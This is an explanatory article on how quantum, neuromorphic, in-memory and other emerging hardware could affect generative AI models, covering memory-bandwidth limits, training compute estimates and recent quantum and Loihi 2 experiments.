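# How emerging computing hardware could change what generative AI models can do

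## How hardware sets the limits of generative models

A generative model is a program that produces text, images, sound, code or other data by sampling from patterns learned in training. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use generative models, as do image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Almost all generative models run on accelerators, which are digital silicon chips built for the arithmetic of AI. The most common are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies and laboratories are also building computers that work on other principles, including quantum computers, chips modelled on the brain, and processors that calculate with light or thermal noise. These machines could make generative models more capable, only cheaper, or neither, depending on which part of the work they speed up.

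A model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training. The computer stores them in large tables called matrices. To process text, it splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token. The last step gives a probability for every token that might come next. The computer picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

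The random draw takes very little of the computation. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta whose weights anyone can download, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, according to How To Scale Your Model, an online textbook by researchers from Google DeepMind. The computer does some 140 billion operations to calculate the probabilities of all these tokens, and then picks one. Hardware designed mainly for fast sampling would therefore help little unless it also took over the work that comes before the draw.

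Three properties of a machine limit how fast it can train and run a generative model, as How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* explains: how many operations it performs per second, how many bytes per second it can move between memory and the arithmetic units (its memory bandwidth), and how many bytes its memory holds. Training is limited mostly by operations per second, and text generation mostly by memory bandwidth.

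### The size of a training run

A short formula gives the computation that training takes:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For this purpose, the parameters are the weights. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the 6 from the forward and backward passes. Running a token forward through the model takes 2 FLOPs per weight, as above. Training then goes backward through the same matrices and calculates, for each one, how the prediction error would change if the weights changed and how it would change if the matrix's inputs changed. The earlier layers need the second result for their own corrections. Each calculation takes as many FLOPs as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 per weight. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used the same estimate and made it standard.

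For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists that figure for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, peaks at about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40 percent of the peak, ten thousand of them perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second, and the run takes about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days.

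This is an estimate, and the multiplier is uncertain. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, gives a typical range of 5 to 8, which would put the same run between 15 and 24 days. The formula also leaves out part of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the tokens before it. The omitted computation grows with the length of the text. By the textbook's calculation, it equals the rest of the computation at around 64,000 tokens for a model about as wide as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, the formula should use only the active parameters, which are 37 billion of 671 billion in DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese open-weight model.

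In reinforcement learning, developers have a model write trial answers and then adjust its weights according to how well the answers score. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts about 10 FLOPs per weight per token for this, instead of the usual 6, because it adds two forward passes to the normal training computation: one to write each trial answer and one through a reference copy of the model. Reinforcement learning also makes ordinary text generation part of training, and arithmetic speed is usually not what limits text generation.

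### Why memory bandwidth limits text

In training, a chip reads a weight from memory once and applies it to thousands of tokens. It can do the same when processing a user's prompt, because the whole prompt is available at the start. But when the model writes its reply, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip must read all the weights again for every token.

With each weight stored in 8 bits, or one byte, the 70-billion-parameter model's weights fill 70 GB. Nvidia's B200, a GPU of the generation after the H100, reads its memory at 8 TB per second, so one pass over the weights takes 8.75 milliseconds. That allows at most 114 passes per second, which with one user means at most 114 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token takes 0.06 milliseconds at the chip's 16-bit peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so the arithmetic units are busy less than 1 percent of the time.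 A chip with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory would have the same limit of 114 tokens per second, whereas storing each weight in 4 bits would halve the bytes to read and raise the limit to about 229.

Real systems run slower than this limit. The chip must also read the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for all the text so far. For Llama 3 70B at 8 bits, the cache grows to about 5.3 GB at 32,000 tokens, which lowers the limit from 114 to 106 tokens per second. Other delays can matter more. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters serving one user. Nvidia's small L4 chip reached about 81 percent of its peak bandwidth, and the much faster H100 only 27 percent. A device with ten times the peak bandwidth may therefore deliver much less than ten times the speed.

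The usual remedy for idle arithmetic units is to serve many users at once, because one reading of the weights can then produce a token for each user. According to *What is your GPU*, an explainer from the Belgian chip-research centre imec, a B200 needs approximately 280 FLOPs for every byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units occupied. Serving one user provides only two FLOPs per byte. In *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, Yuan and Long (2026) calculate that about 146 simultaneous users would keep the chip fully occupied when the weights have 4 bits each. Mixture-of-experts models need far more users, since each token uses only a few of the model's blocks. For DeepSeek-R1 on H100s, they calculate around 4,700.

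One paper puts the cost of serving DeepSeek-R1 to sixteen people at a comfortable speed on eight H100s at about $21 per million tokens, compared with $0.26 on a cluster of 96 H100s with thousands of users. The paper argues for a rival chip aimed at small operators, so its choice of comparisons should be treated with some care, but the roughly eightyfold gap comes from using the same kind of chip more fully. Sharing chips among more users doesn't remove every limit, because each user needs a separate key-value cache, and attention over that cache stays limited by memory bandwidth however many users there are.

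Spreading a model over more chips also helps, up to a point, and some models are too large for one chip. DeepSeek-R1 has 670 GB of weights, plus 1 GB of cache per user at 32,000 tokens, according to *BOOST* (2026), and a B200 holds less than 200 GB. Several chips reading their shares of the model in parallel have more total bandwidth, but they must keep exchanging results. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* gives a fixed delay of 30 microseconds for each exchange among H100s, however small the message. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so with two exchanges per layer, a common arrangement, the delays alone add up to 4.8 milliseconds per token. Epoch AI finds that once operators have tuned everything else, generation speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the speed takes eight times the bandwidth.

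Designers of conventional chips have already tried to get around slow memory. The start-up Groq built chips that keep all data in fast on-chip memory, which transfers about 80 TB per second. Each chip holds only 230 MB, so serving a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 576 of them, which together generate about 300 tokens per second for each user, according to Patel and Singh.

Moving data also uses energy, and much of the appeal of unconventional hardware is that it could reduce that use. Patel and Singh put one 64-bit read from off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for a floating-point operation. These figures are for an older generation of chip technology, so only the rough size of the gap applies to newer chips. The gap is large enough that a chip which never moved its weights could in principle save most of the energy used to generate text, even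 if its arithmetic were no more efficient than a GPU's.

Image generators place different demands on hardware than language models do. Most use diffusion: they start with random noise across the whole picture and remove it in a series of steps, running the model once at each step. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, find that diffusion increases only the demand for arithmetic, whereas mixture-of-experts models, long contexts and reasoning all increase the demands on memory. The same device could therefore help a chatbot a lot and an image generator only a little, or the reverse.

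### Four routes from hardware to capability

Better hardware can change what generative models do in four ways, and claims about new machines often slide from one to another.

New hardware can allow larger training runs. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, which measures its error in predicting the next token, falls as a smooth power law as training compute grows. With model size and data scaled to match, the exponent was about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, a smaller absolute reduction each time. They fitted the power law on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and noted that the curve must eventually flatten. The power law also doesn't predict how much a given reduction in loss will improve a model's useful abilities.

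Faster generation can allow more computation per answer. Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they reply, and each of those tokens takes about as much computation as a visible one. At 114 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 88 seconds, and at twice that speed they take 44. Epoch AI notes that developers once considered 10 tokens per second fast enough because it matched human reading speed. Reasoning models and agents have made that standard obsolete.

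New hardware can make generative models cheaper and more widely available, by lowering large providers' prices or by letting people run models on their own machines. Much of the demand seems to be unmet. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

Finally, new hardware might carry out computations that are not feasible on present machines. An ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could reproduce anything a quantum computer does. But for certain problems, the best known conventional methods take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so they become infeasible beyond a modest size. The standard example is calculating the exact behaviour of molecules.

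Larger runs, longer reasoning and wider access are changes of degree, because a buyer with enough money and patience could get the same output from chips on sale today. New hardware would bring a change of kind only if it could do computations that present machines can't. Even so, a thousandfold drop in cost would probably change what people do with generative models more than a quantum speedup on a narrow problem would.

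### The hardware and the three positions

Here, "conventional chip" means any digital silicon accelerator, however specialised, including GPUs, TPUs and Groq's chips. The alternatives fall into five families.

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. Quantum algorithms arrange operations on these qubits so that wrong answers tend to cancel out. Qubits are prone to error, so large calculations will probably need logical qubits, which are error-corrected units built from many physical qubits.

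Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain, typically by keeping memory beside computation and working only when signals arrive. In-memory computing does the arithmetic where the weights are stored. In one common version, each weight is stored as the electrical conductance of a tiny component in a grid, and the currents through the grid add up to give the result of a matrix multiplication.

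Optical processors perform part of a computation with light, for instance by passing beams through components that weaken or combine them. Thermodynamic computers use random physical fluctuations, such as electrical noise, to draw samples from a probability distribution the user has programmed.

One camp expects quantum computers to give generative models new abilities. Of the three positions, only this one depends on a change in kind rather than degree. It requires a working quantum computer that has a large advantage on some problem involved in producing text, images or code. The multiplications that make up most of a model's computation are not an obvious candidate.

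A second camp looks to physics-based chips (optical, thermodynamic and analog) and brain-inspired designs to remove the energy limit. Moving data does use a lot of energy, which supports their case. The savings must survive once the efficient part is built into a full system, but the claim doesn't depend on a new kind of computation.

The third camp expects most of the gains to come from improving conventional chips and using more of them. Slow memory is an obstacle. Ma and Patterson note that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. But designers can work on memory too. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much as its raw 8-bit computing speed. Patel and Singh, who surveyed the whole field, judge neuromorphic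 and optical hardware promising but not ready for production with the largest models.

The camps overlap more than their slogans suggest. *RTA: Future Computing* (2025), a UK government briefing, predicts that new kinds of computing will join conventional machines in hybrid systems and are unlikely to replace them entirely. One of its examples is optical links that speed up communication between chips, which both the second and third camps could reasonably count as their own.

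## The case that quantum computers will improve generative models

Generating text or images means drawing samples from a probability distribution, and a quantum computer draws a sample every time someone measures its qubits. Some physicists and companies conclude from this that quantum computers are well suited to generative AI. They can point to proofs of very large advantages on specially chosen problems and to a few experiments with small gains.

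### How a quantum circuit generates samples

A register of n ordinary bits holds one string of 0s and 1s. The state of n qubits, written |ψ⟩, has a number called an amplitude for each of the 2^n possible strings. A state with more than one non-zero amplitude is called a superposition. Amplitudes are related to probabilities, but they can be negative or complex.

Measuring the qubits gives a single string and destroys the superposition. The probability of getting the string x is

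p(x) = |⟨x|ψ⟩|²

where ⟨x|ψ⟩ is the amplitude of x. This is the Born rule. If two qubits have amplitude 0.6 for 00 and −0.8 for 11, a measurement gives 00 with probability 0.36 and 11 with probability 0.64, and never gives 01 or 10.

The minus sign doesn't affect that measurement, but it can matter if more operations come first, because amplitudes of opposite sign cancel when they combine. This is called interference. For example, a standard operation called the Hadamard gate turns a qubit in state 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, so measuring it then would give either result with equal probability. Applying the gate a second time before measuring returns the qubit to 0 with certainty, whereas a second coin toss would still be random. The two contributions to the amplitude of 1 are +1/2 and −1/2, so they cancel.

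A quantum circuit is a sequence of such gates, many of which have an adjustable angle. These angles act as the model's weights, and training adjusts them until the measured strings resemble the training data. Researchers call a circuit used this way a Born machine. Unlike a language model, a Born machine doesn't calculate the probabilities explicitly, because the gates shape the amplitudes and measurement draws a string. It could therefore replace both the draw and the compute-intensive calculation before it, provided that a practical circuit can represent the desired distribution.

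*Quantum Generative Modeling with a Coherent Memory* (Slim, Monaco and colleagues, 2026) points out that the simplest Born machines need one qubit for every bit of the sample. A 512-by-512-pixel colour image has about 6.3 million bits, whereas the IBM Heron processors used in several 2026 experiments have 156 qubits.

### What its advocates expect

Quantinuum, a company that builds quantum computers, makes the broadest claims. Its researchers predict in *Quantum Computers Will Make AI Better* that quantum technology will "fundamentally reshape AI" by cutting costs and making larger systems practical. They are rebuilding the parts of language models, including word embeddings and transformers (the design behind most chatbots), to suit quantum hardware.

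The Quantum Insider's *'Gen QAI' Knocking on The Door* reports early results, including a film-review classifier that matched conventional models using four qubits. Four qubits have only 16 amplitudes, so any phone could simulate them. The result suggests that a small model was enough for the task, not that the task needed a quantum computer. Quantinuum also reports using 30,000 times less energy than a supercomputer, but the task was random circuit sampling, which involves running random quantum circuits and measuring the output and is unrelated to language. The company's founder, Ilyas Khan, accepts that useful systems will need quantum computers that ordinary machines can't simulate.

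Quantinuum (2025) announced a different plan in February, in which its H2 quantum computer generates data for training other AI systems. Maria Spiropulu, a particle physicist at Caltech, and Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, make a fuller case for this in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026). They note that a chemistry model can only be as accurate as its training data, and that the behavior of strongly interacting electrons is hard to calculate on conventional computers. A quantum computer could supply better data on molecules, or on the plasma inside a fusion experiment, where measurements are almost impossible. The model could still run on conventional chips. This seems the most plausible way for quantum computers to improve generative models, though it applies to scientific models much more than to chatbots.

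Spiropulu and Neven also hope that quantum computers will reduce the computation needed for training. Suppose a network has n weights and learns from n examples over t passes. Conventional training takes effort proportional to t × n², because each pass sends n examples through n weights. For certain networks, a proposed quantum algorithm would reduce this to n + t × log n, because it loads the data once and each pass after that adds only log n. With a trillion examples and ten passes, that is about 10^12 steps instead of 10^25. But the algorithm requires a quantum memory, called QRAM, that can look up the whole dataset in superposition, and they describe large-scale QRAM as "still aspirational".

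Their most general argument is that the laws of nature determine which operations a machine can perform, so the most advanced AI will eventually use the richest operations available, which are quantum. They predict that AI will have become "Quantum AI" by the field's hundredth anniversary, in the 2050s by the usual dating. That could happen without any change to how AI systems generate text, if they used quantum computers for chemistry as they now use calculators. Their table of quantum learning methods lists a practical advantage in generating images and videos as "not yet established".

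### Learning from data too large to store

Quantum computers have few proven advantages on useful problems outside code-breaking and simulating physics. The most important recent addition comes from Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), who prove in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* that a small quantum computer can learn from a stream of ordinary data with exponentially less memory than any conventional machine would need.

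The theorems cover three tasks: solving systems of linear equations, sorting items into two classes, and dimension reduction, which here means finding the single direction along which the data vary most. In the classification task, a machine sees random items from a set of N, such as film reviews, each with D features and a label. It must find the boundary that best separates the two classes and then label new items. A quantum computer can do this from roughly N samples with a number of qubits that grows only as a power of log D. A conventional machine with memory of order D^0.99 can't do it from the same number of samples, even with unlimited time. If the data drift while the underlying rule stays the same, the conventional machine needs vastly more samples.

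Quantum algorithms of this sort need to query the whole dataset in superposition. Zhao and colleagues build each query out of the passing stream, without storing the data, by a method they call quantum oracle sketching. In the simplest case, each of N possible inputs x has a value f(x) of 0 or 1, and the algorithm needs an operation that reverses the sign of the amplitude of every x for which f(x) = 1. An amplitude is a complex number, which one can picture as an arrow, and turning the arrow through half a circle reverses its sign. The computer builds up that half-turn gradually:

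1. A random sample arrives, consisting of an input x and its value f(x).
2. If f(x) is 1, the computer turns the amplitude of x through a small angle, πN/M, where M is the total number of samples it will use. It leaves all other amplitudes alone.
3. It discards the sample.
4. After M samples, each input has come up about M/N times, so the small turns add up to about π, or half a circle.

With a million possible inputs and 100 million samples, each input comes up about 100 times and turns by 1.8 degrees each time. Chance variation in these counts causes errors, but Zhao and colleagues prove that the error is proportional to N/M, where N is the number of possible inputs and M is the number of samples, because turns for different inputs don't interfere with one another. For random operations in general, the error would be about N²/M, and the extra samples needed would eliminate the advantage.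 An algorithm that makes Q queries needs about N × Q² samples for a given accuracy, since it must build Q queries and each must be Q times more precise.

The computation ends with a small quantum state that encodes the answer. Measuring many copies of it in different ways gives a compact description, known as a classical shadow, which an ordinary computer can use to label any number of new items. So the quantum computer is needed only for learning.

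The proof that conventional machines fail is about how much they can remember. Zhao and colleagues construct data in which each useful piece of information is spread over blocks of N noisy samples, so a machine must carry information from one block to the next. With S bits of memory, it can carry at most S bits across each boundary, and M samples contain about M/N boundaries. If the problem requires Q_C conventional queries' worth of information, then S × M/N must be at least about Q_C. Substituting the N × Q² samples that the quantum method uses gives

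S ≥ Q_C / Q², up to a constant.

For one known problem, a quantum algorithm needs a fixed number of queries, while a conventional one needs nearly N queries and therefore nearly N bits of memory.

Zhao and colleagues also estimated the savings on real data, using film reviews from the Internet Movie Database and gene activity in blood cells. Their method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits. If one qubit is counted as one stored number, that is about ten thousand times less memory than the conventional streaming methods they tested, and a million times less than methods that store the data. They calculated the quantum performance from the algorithm's guarantees, without running or simulating the full circuits.

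The data proven to be hard for conventional computers are artificial. Zhao and colleagues answer that a conventional algorithm that works on all data would have to handle these too. That is true, but real data such as film reviews may well be easier, and the team left comparisons with methods tailored to each dataset for later work. The advantage is also in memory and not necessarily in time. They acknowledge that a conventional machine with room to store the whole dataset takes comparable time and may be faster in practice. AI developers usually have that room. The 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 take up about 60 TB at four bytes each, a modest amount of storage for a data centre.

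The theorems are about classifying and compressing data. Zhao and colleagues mention next-word prediction as one thing a machine might learn from a stream, but they prove nothing about it. The method also would not ease the memory-bandwidth limit on text generation.

### Distributions that conventional machines can't sample

*Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2025) defines a generative quantum advantage as a case where a quantum computer can learn to produce the desired outputs substantially better than any conventional computer. Several groups had already run quantum circuits whose output conventional computers can't feasibly sample, but nobody knew how to learn such circuits efficiently from data.

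Their solution reverses the roles in Zhao and colleagues' method, so that a conventional computer trains the model and only a quantum computer can run it. The model takes a string of bits as input and produces another string at random. The more 0s the input contains, the harder it is for a conventional computer to sample the output. The training data include outputs for many inputs with fewer 0s, which an efficient conventional algorithm can use to recover the circuit's parameters. The model can then generate outputs for the hardest input, which is all 0s. Most complexity theorists accept the conjecture that no conventional algorithm can do this efficiently.

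Huang and colleagues chose a set of parameters, generated data from the resulting circuit, and learned the parameters back from the data. They gave the same data to a transformer and a decision-tree model. Both models did well on small circuits but fell behind as the circuits grew. The largest run used 68 qubits over 12 time steps, which is equivalent to a much shallower circuit on 816 qubits (68 × 12).

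Huang and colleagues say that conventional computers can probably still simulate 816 of these shallow qubits. To go beyond what conventional computers can simulate, they proved that an earlier 67-qubit experiment corresponds to a trainable model with 34,304 shallow qubits, and they estimate that about a million samples would be enough to learn it. Their claim to have passed the conventional limit therefore rests on a proof combined with older measurements.

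The quantum model had a large advantage because the data came from the same family of circuits. It already had the circuit's layout and only had to find the settings, while the transformer had to learn to imitate a quantum device from scratch. On photographs or English prose, the transformer might have the advantage. Huang and colleagues list the search for practical data distributions among the remaining steps. In *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*, a review from Google's AI and quantum laboratories, Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026) accept the result but write that a definitive advantage on real-world problems "has proven difficult" to establish. They add that models that are easy to train may also be easier to simulate.

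In August 2026, Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues at IBM compared quantum circuits with language models in *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*. They proved two results without relying on any unproven conjecture.

One theoretical result compares transformers with quantum circuits on a chain of lookups, in which each table entry gives the position to look up in the next table. A transformer passes only a limited amount of information between positions in each layer. Arunachalam and colleagues prove that, with a fixed number of layers, a transformer's width must grow as a power of the input length n to solve their version of the problem. A quantum circuit with one conventional AND gate at the end can solve it with a depth that grows very slowly, as log log n.

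The other result concerns diffusion language models, which start with a fully masked text and fill in several tokens per round. Tokens filled in during the same round are independent, given what is already visible. The task is to produce many blocks of random bits, each containing an even number of 1s. In a two-bit block, only 00 and 11 are allowed, but two independent coin tosses give 01 or 10 half the time. The model could leave the last bit of each block for a later round, but it would then have to work out whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, which shallow classical circuits provably can't do for long blocks. A quantum circuit of fixed depth can produce the blocks.

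These limits apply to two architectures but not to conventional computers, which can follow a chain of lookups or produce bits with an even number of 1s using a few lines of ordinary code. The proofs also apply only to transformers that write no intermediate reasoning and diffusion models that write very little. Arunachalam and colleagues say it is "entirely conceivable" that both tasks are easy for models that do a reasonable amount of reasoning, as current models do. The results give a developer little reason to buy a quantum computer, but they could reveal weaknesses worth fixing in software.

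### A quantum circuit inside Llama

The Spanish company Multiverse Computing has tried adding quantum operations to an existing language model. In May 2026, Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues reported in *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* that a small quantum component lowered the perplexity of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by 1.4 percent. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

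The component is an adapter, a small set of new weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. It sits in the seventh attention layer, where each token is a list of 4,096 numbers. The adapter splits this list into 1,024 groups of four and rotates each group separately. A rotation in four dimensions has six adjustable parameters, so the rotations have 6,144 in total.

Each group of four numbers fits into the amplitudes of two qubits. The processor prepares the qubits with those amplitudes, applies the rotation as a quantum gate, and measures the qubits. It repeats this 8,192 times, and the square roots of the observed frequencies give the sizes of the four output numbers. Measurement doesn't reveal their signs, so the adapter copies the signs from the input.

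Aizpurua and colleagues trained the adapter entirely on conventional hardware. They also used conventional hardware to calculate the main result, a fall in perplexity from 8.877 to 8.752, because measuring it on the quantum processor would have cost too much. With simulated hardware noise, the perplexity was 8.759. The 156-qubit IBM machine ran the adapter for individual answers, including two multiple-choice questions that the original model had got wrong. One full run took about 4 hours and 24 minutes. Judging by the number of circuits, it processed 83 tokens, including the prompt, at around three minutes each. Accuracy on standard knowledge tests changed by less than one percentage point, so the two corrected answers are weak evidence of a better model.

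In one sense, a conventional adapter of equal size would certainly do as well, because this adapter is a conventional one. It multiplies four numbers by a four-by-four matrix, which an ordinary chip can do almost instantly, and the best perplexity came from doing it that way, without quantum noise. Aizpurua and colleagues say that ordinary computers can simulate the circuits and that the run demonstrates feasibility, and they claim no computational advantage.

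Restricting an adapter to quantum-compatible operations could still make better use of a small number of parameters. The Llama experiment doesn't settle this, because its controls were much larger. A full-size rotation with 8.38 million parameters improved perplexity by 2.9 percent, and an unrestricted matrix with 16.77 million improved it by 3.3 percent. Aizpurua and colleagues take this as favourable to their small adapter, which got almost half the gain with about 2,700 times fewer parameters. But they didn't test an ordinary adapter with 6,000 parameters on Llama, and it might have done just as well, since gains usually diminish as adapters grow.

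Their experiments on a smaller model, SmolLM2, allow a closer comparison. They compressed the model, which raised its perplexity to 35.31, and then added adapters of many sizes to all 210 of its projection layers. Pairing results with similar parameter counts gives:

| Unrestricted adapter: parameters | Perplexity | Quantum-compatible adapter: parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 505,000 | 34.23 | 442,000 | 34.38 |
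| 1.01 million | 33.79 | 948,000 | 34.01 |
| 4.04 million | 32.47 | 3.98 million | 32.88 |
| 8.09 million | 31.37 | 8.66 million | 32.14 |
| 17.5 million | 30.15 | 20.8 million | 31.25 |

The unrestricted adapter did better in every pair, and in the last two it also had fewer parameters. The smaller differences could be noise, since each configuration has only one figure, but none of these results is evidence for the quantum-compatible form.

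Aizpurua and colleagues hope to gain an advantage from larger circuits. A ten-qubit circuit with about 2,000 adjustable angles performs a rotation that would take about 524,000 parameters to specify in the form they currently use. This comparison overstates the circuit's advantage, because the circuit can perform only a small fraction of all such rotations. A conventional computer could also store the same 2,000 angles and apply the gates one by one to 1,024 amplitudes. A memory saving would therefore have to come from circuits too large to simulate, but in the noise simulations, going from two qubits to three already made the model's output collapse.

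### A small advantage from quantum memory

Slim and colleagues, most of them at the German particle-physics laboratory DESY, asked more directly whether quantum effects improve a generative model. Their September 2026 design produces a sample in pieces, so it doesn't need one qubit per bit. In each round, a few working qubits interact with a few memory qubits. The machine measures the working qubits to get the next piece of the sample, then resets them. It never measures the memory qubits, which carry information from one round to the next. Five qubits can thus generate a simulated particle shower (the cascade that a particle sets off in a detector) recorded in 368 cells.

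The researchers compared each model with two controls to find out what the quantum memory contributed. One was identical except that they destroyed the memory's superposition after every round. The other, trained with the same loss and budget, was a hidden Markov model, a conventional model that moves randomly among a fixed number of internal states and produces an output at each step.

Two memory qubits have four levels. On held-out particle showers, the four-level quantum model had a 15 percent lower error than a four-state conventional model after both had trained to convergence. The conventional model needed about six states to match it, and 6.2 in a second test on handwritten digits recorded as pen strokes. The copies without superposition also had clearly higher error, which ties the benefit to a quantum effect and not merely to the shape of the circuit.

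This evidence is stronger because neither the digits nor the showers came from a quantum circuit. A quantum resource helped a generative model learn data that nobody had designed to suit it. But the practical benefit is tiny. Tracking six states takes about 2.6 bits, so two qubits saved about 0.6 of a bit. Slim and colleagues note that ordinary computers can simulate all of their models, and that conventional shower simulators produce better showers. They ran only the first 12 of 369 rounds on an IBM processor, and about two-thirds of the correlation between rounds survived the noise.

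The advantage would matter more if it grew with the size of the memory, but so far it hasn't. With eight levels, the quantum model was ahead after short training, but its lead disappeared with longer training. The test may be at fault, because by then all the models were close to the lowest error possible with their coarse method of turning measurements into numbers. Slim and colleagues propose repeating the comparison with a finer method, which would show whether larger quantum memories have an advantage that the present test can't detect.

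## The case for brain-inspired chips and computing inside memory

Moving weights out of memory uses a lot of energy. Supporters of brain-inspired chips argue that computing where the weights are stored could let a chip run larger models, or run them for longer, on the same power. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and has no separate memory, because the connections between its neurons both store what it has learned and take part in the processing. IBM researchers make this argument in engineering terms in *Analog in-memory computing for large language model inference*.

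The possible energy saving depends on how many users share the hardware. By Patel and Singh's figures for older chips, reading 70 billion 8-bit weights for one user takes 11 to 23 joules per token, while the arithmetic takes about half a joule. If 100 users share each reading, it takes 0.1 to 0.2 joules per token, which is less than the arithmetic, though reading each user's key-value cache adds to that. The saving should therefore be largest for phones, robots and people who want very fast answers, and smaller for a busy data centre.

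### Spiking neurons

The neuromorphic chips closest to the brain use spiking neurons. Each neuron keeps a running total, called its potential, and updates it at every time step:

new potential = λ × old potential + the weights of all inputs that have just fired

The factor λ is slightly below 1, so old inputs gradually fade. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a spike to the neurons it connects to, and its potential returns to zero. With λ = 0.9, a threshold of 1 and an input of 0.4 at every step, the potential goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.084, so the neuron fires on the third step.

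Communicating through spikes can save energy in two ways. First, all spikes are the same size, so the receiving neuron adds a weight instead of multiplying by it. Second, the chip does no work on a neuron's outgoing connections when the neuron doesn't spike, an approach called event-driven computation.

Event-driven computation saves energy only when few neurons are active. Two layers of 4,096 neurons have about 16.8 million connections between them. If a tenth of the first layer fires, the chip does about 1.7 million additions, but it also has to route each spike and look up its weights. If this overhead made each addition use five times as much energy as one step of an ordinary matrix multiplication, the chip would match a GPU's energy use at 20 percent activity and exceed it above that. Each spike also carries little information, so a neuron that encodes a number in its firing rate needs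 many time steps to encode it precisely.

Hala Point, an Intel research machine, shows how much efficiency figures depend on sparsity. Intel announced it in April 2024 as the world's largest neuromorphic system, with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, 1.15 billion neurons and a maximum power of 2,600 watts. Intel reported more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt on conventional neural networks. In the test network, however, engineers had removed nine out of ten connections, only 10 percent of neurons were active, and the input was random noise. Intel also reported a headline speed of 20 quadrillion operations per second. That is about 50 times the number of connections the machine can process per second, so it probably includes operations that the chips skipped.

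Language models rely on dense matrix multiplications, in which most of the numbers are not zero. NeuroSYNC's *Written Evidence Submitted by the UK Multidisciplinary Centre for Neuromorphic Computing*, given to a parliamentary committee in May 2026, cites energy savings of 100 to 1,000 times for neuromorphic chips on sparse tasks such as recognising spoken keywords. It also says that the chips don't yet match these savings on the dense multiplications that dominate language-model training.

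### A language model on Loihi 2

One response is to change the model. Researchers have built language models out of spiking neurons, including SpikeGPT in 2023. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a brain-inspired chip to run a 370-million-parameter model whose neurons send each other 16-bit numbers instead of spikes. The savings come from the model's design, which needs no matrix multiplication in the usual sense.

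Every weight in the model's large matrices is −1, 0 or +1, times a scale shared by the whole matrix. Applying such a matrix means adding some inputs, subtracting others and skipping the rest, and about 35 percent of the weights are zero. The model also has no attention. It keeps a list of numbers of fixed length, called a hidden state, and updates it with each token:

new state = f × old state + (1 − f) × new content

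The model uses the current token to calculate f, which lies between 0 and 1, and the new content. It has no key-value cache, so its speed and energy use stay the same however long the text gets, but it must compress all the text so far into a fixed-length list.

On 24 Loihi 2 chips, the model generated 41.5 tokens per second at 405 millijoules per token. Abreu and colleagues compared this with two transformers of 400 and 500 million parameters on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU for robots and other devices. The transformers generated 13 to 15 tokens per second at 719 to about 1,200 millijoules each, so Loihi 2 was almost three times as fast and used roughly half the energy per token. Its lead was smaller when processing prompts. It processed 6,632 tokens per second at 3.7 millijoules each, while the better transformer, at its best prompt length, processed 3,861 at 4.4 millijoules each.

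The researchers measured the speed and energy use of the 24-chip system directly, but the system didn't include the model's input and output layers. The output layer would need about seven more chips. An earlier estimate based on a single chip was 59 millijoules per token, and the full set used seven times as much. During generation, only one chip works at a time, and the other 23 still draw power while they wait.

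At least one of the Jetson transformers was also a better model. Qwen, which has 500 million parameters, averaged 51.1 percent on six language tests, compared with 39.6 percent for the model without matrix multiplication. Training probably explains most of this gap, because a transformer the same size as the Loihi model, from the same earlier study, scored only 41.1 percent.

### NorthPole

IBM's NorthPole chip borrows only one feature of the brain, the placement of memory next to processing. It is a digital chip with no spikes, so the third camp could reasonably count it as conventional. It has 256 cores, each with its own memory. These memories and a shared buffer hold 224 MB in total, and the cores read their own memory at a combined 13 TB per second. Groq's chips work on much the same principle.

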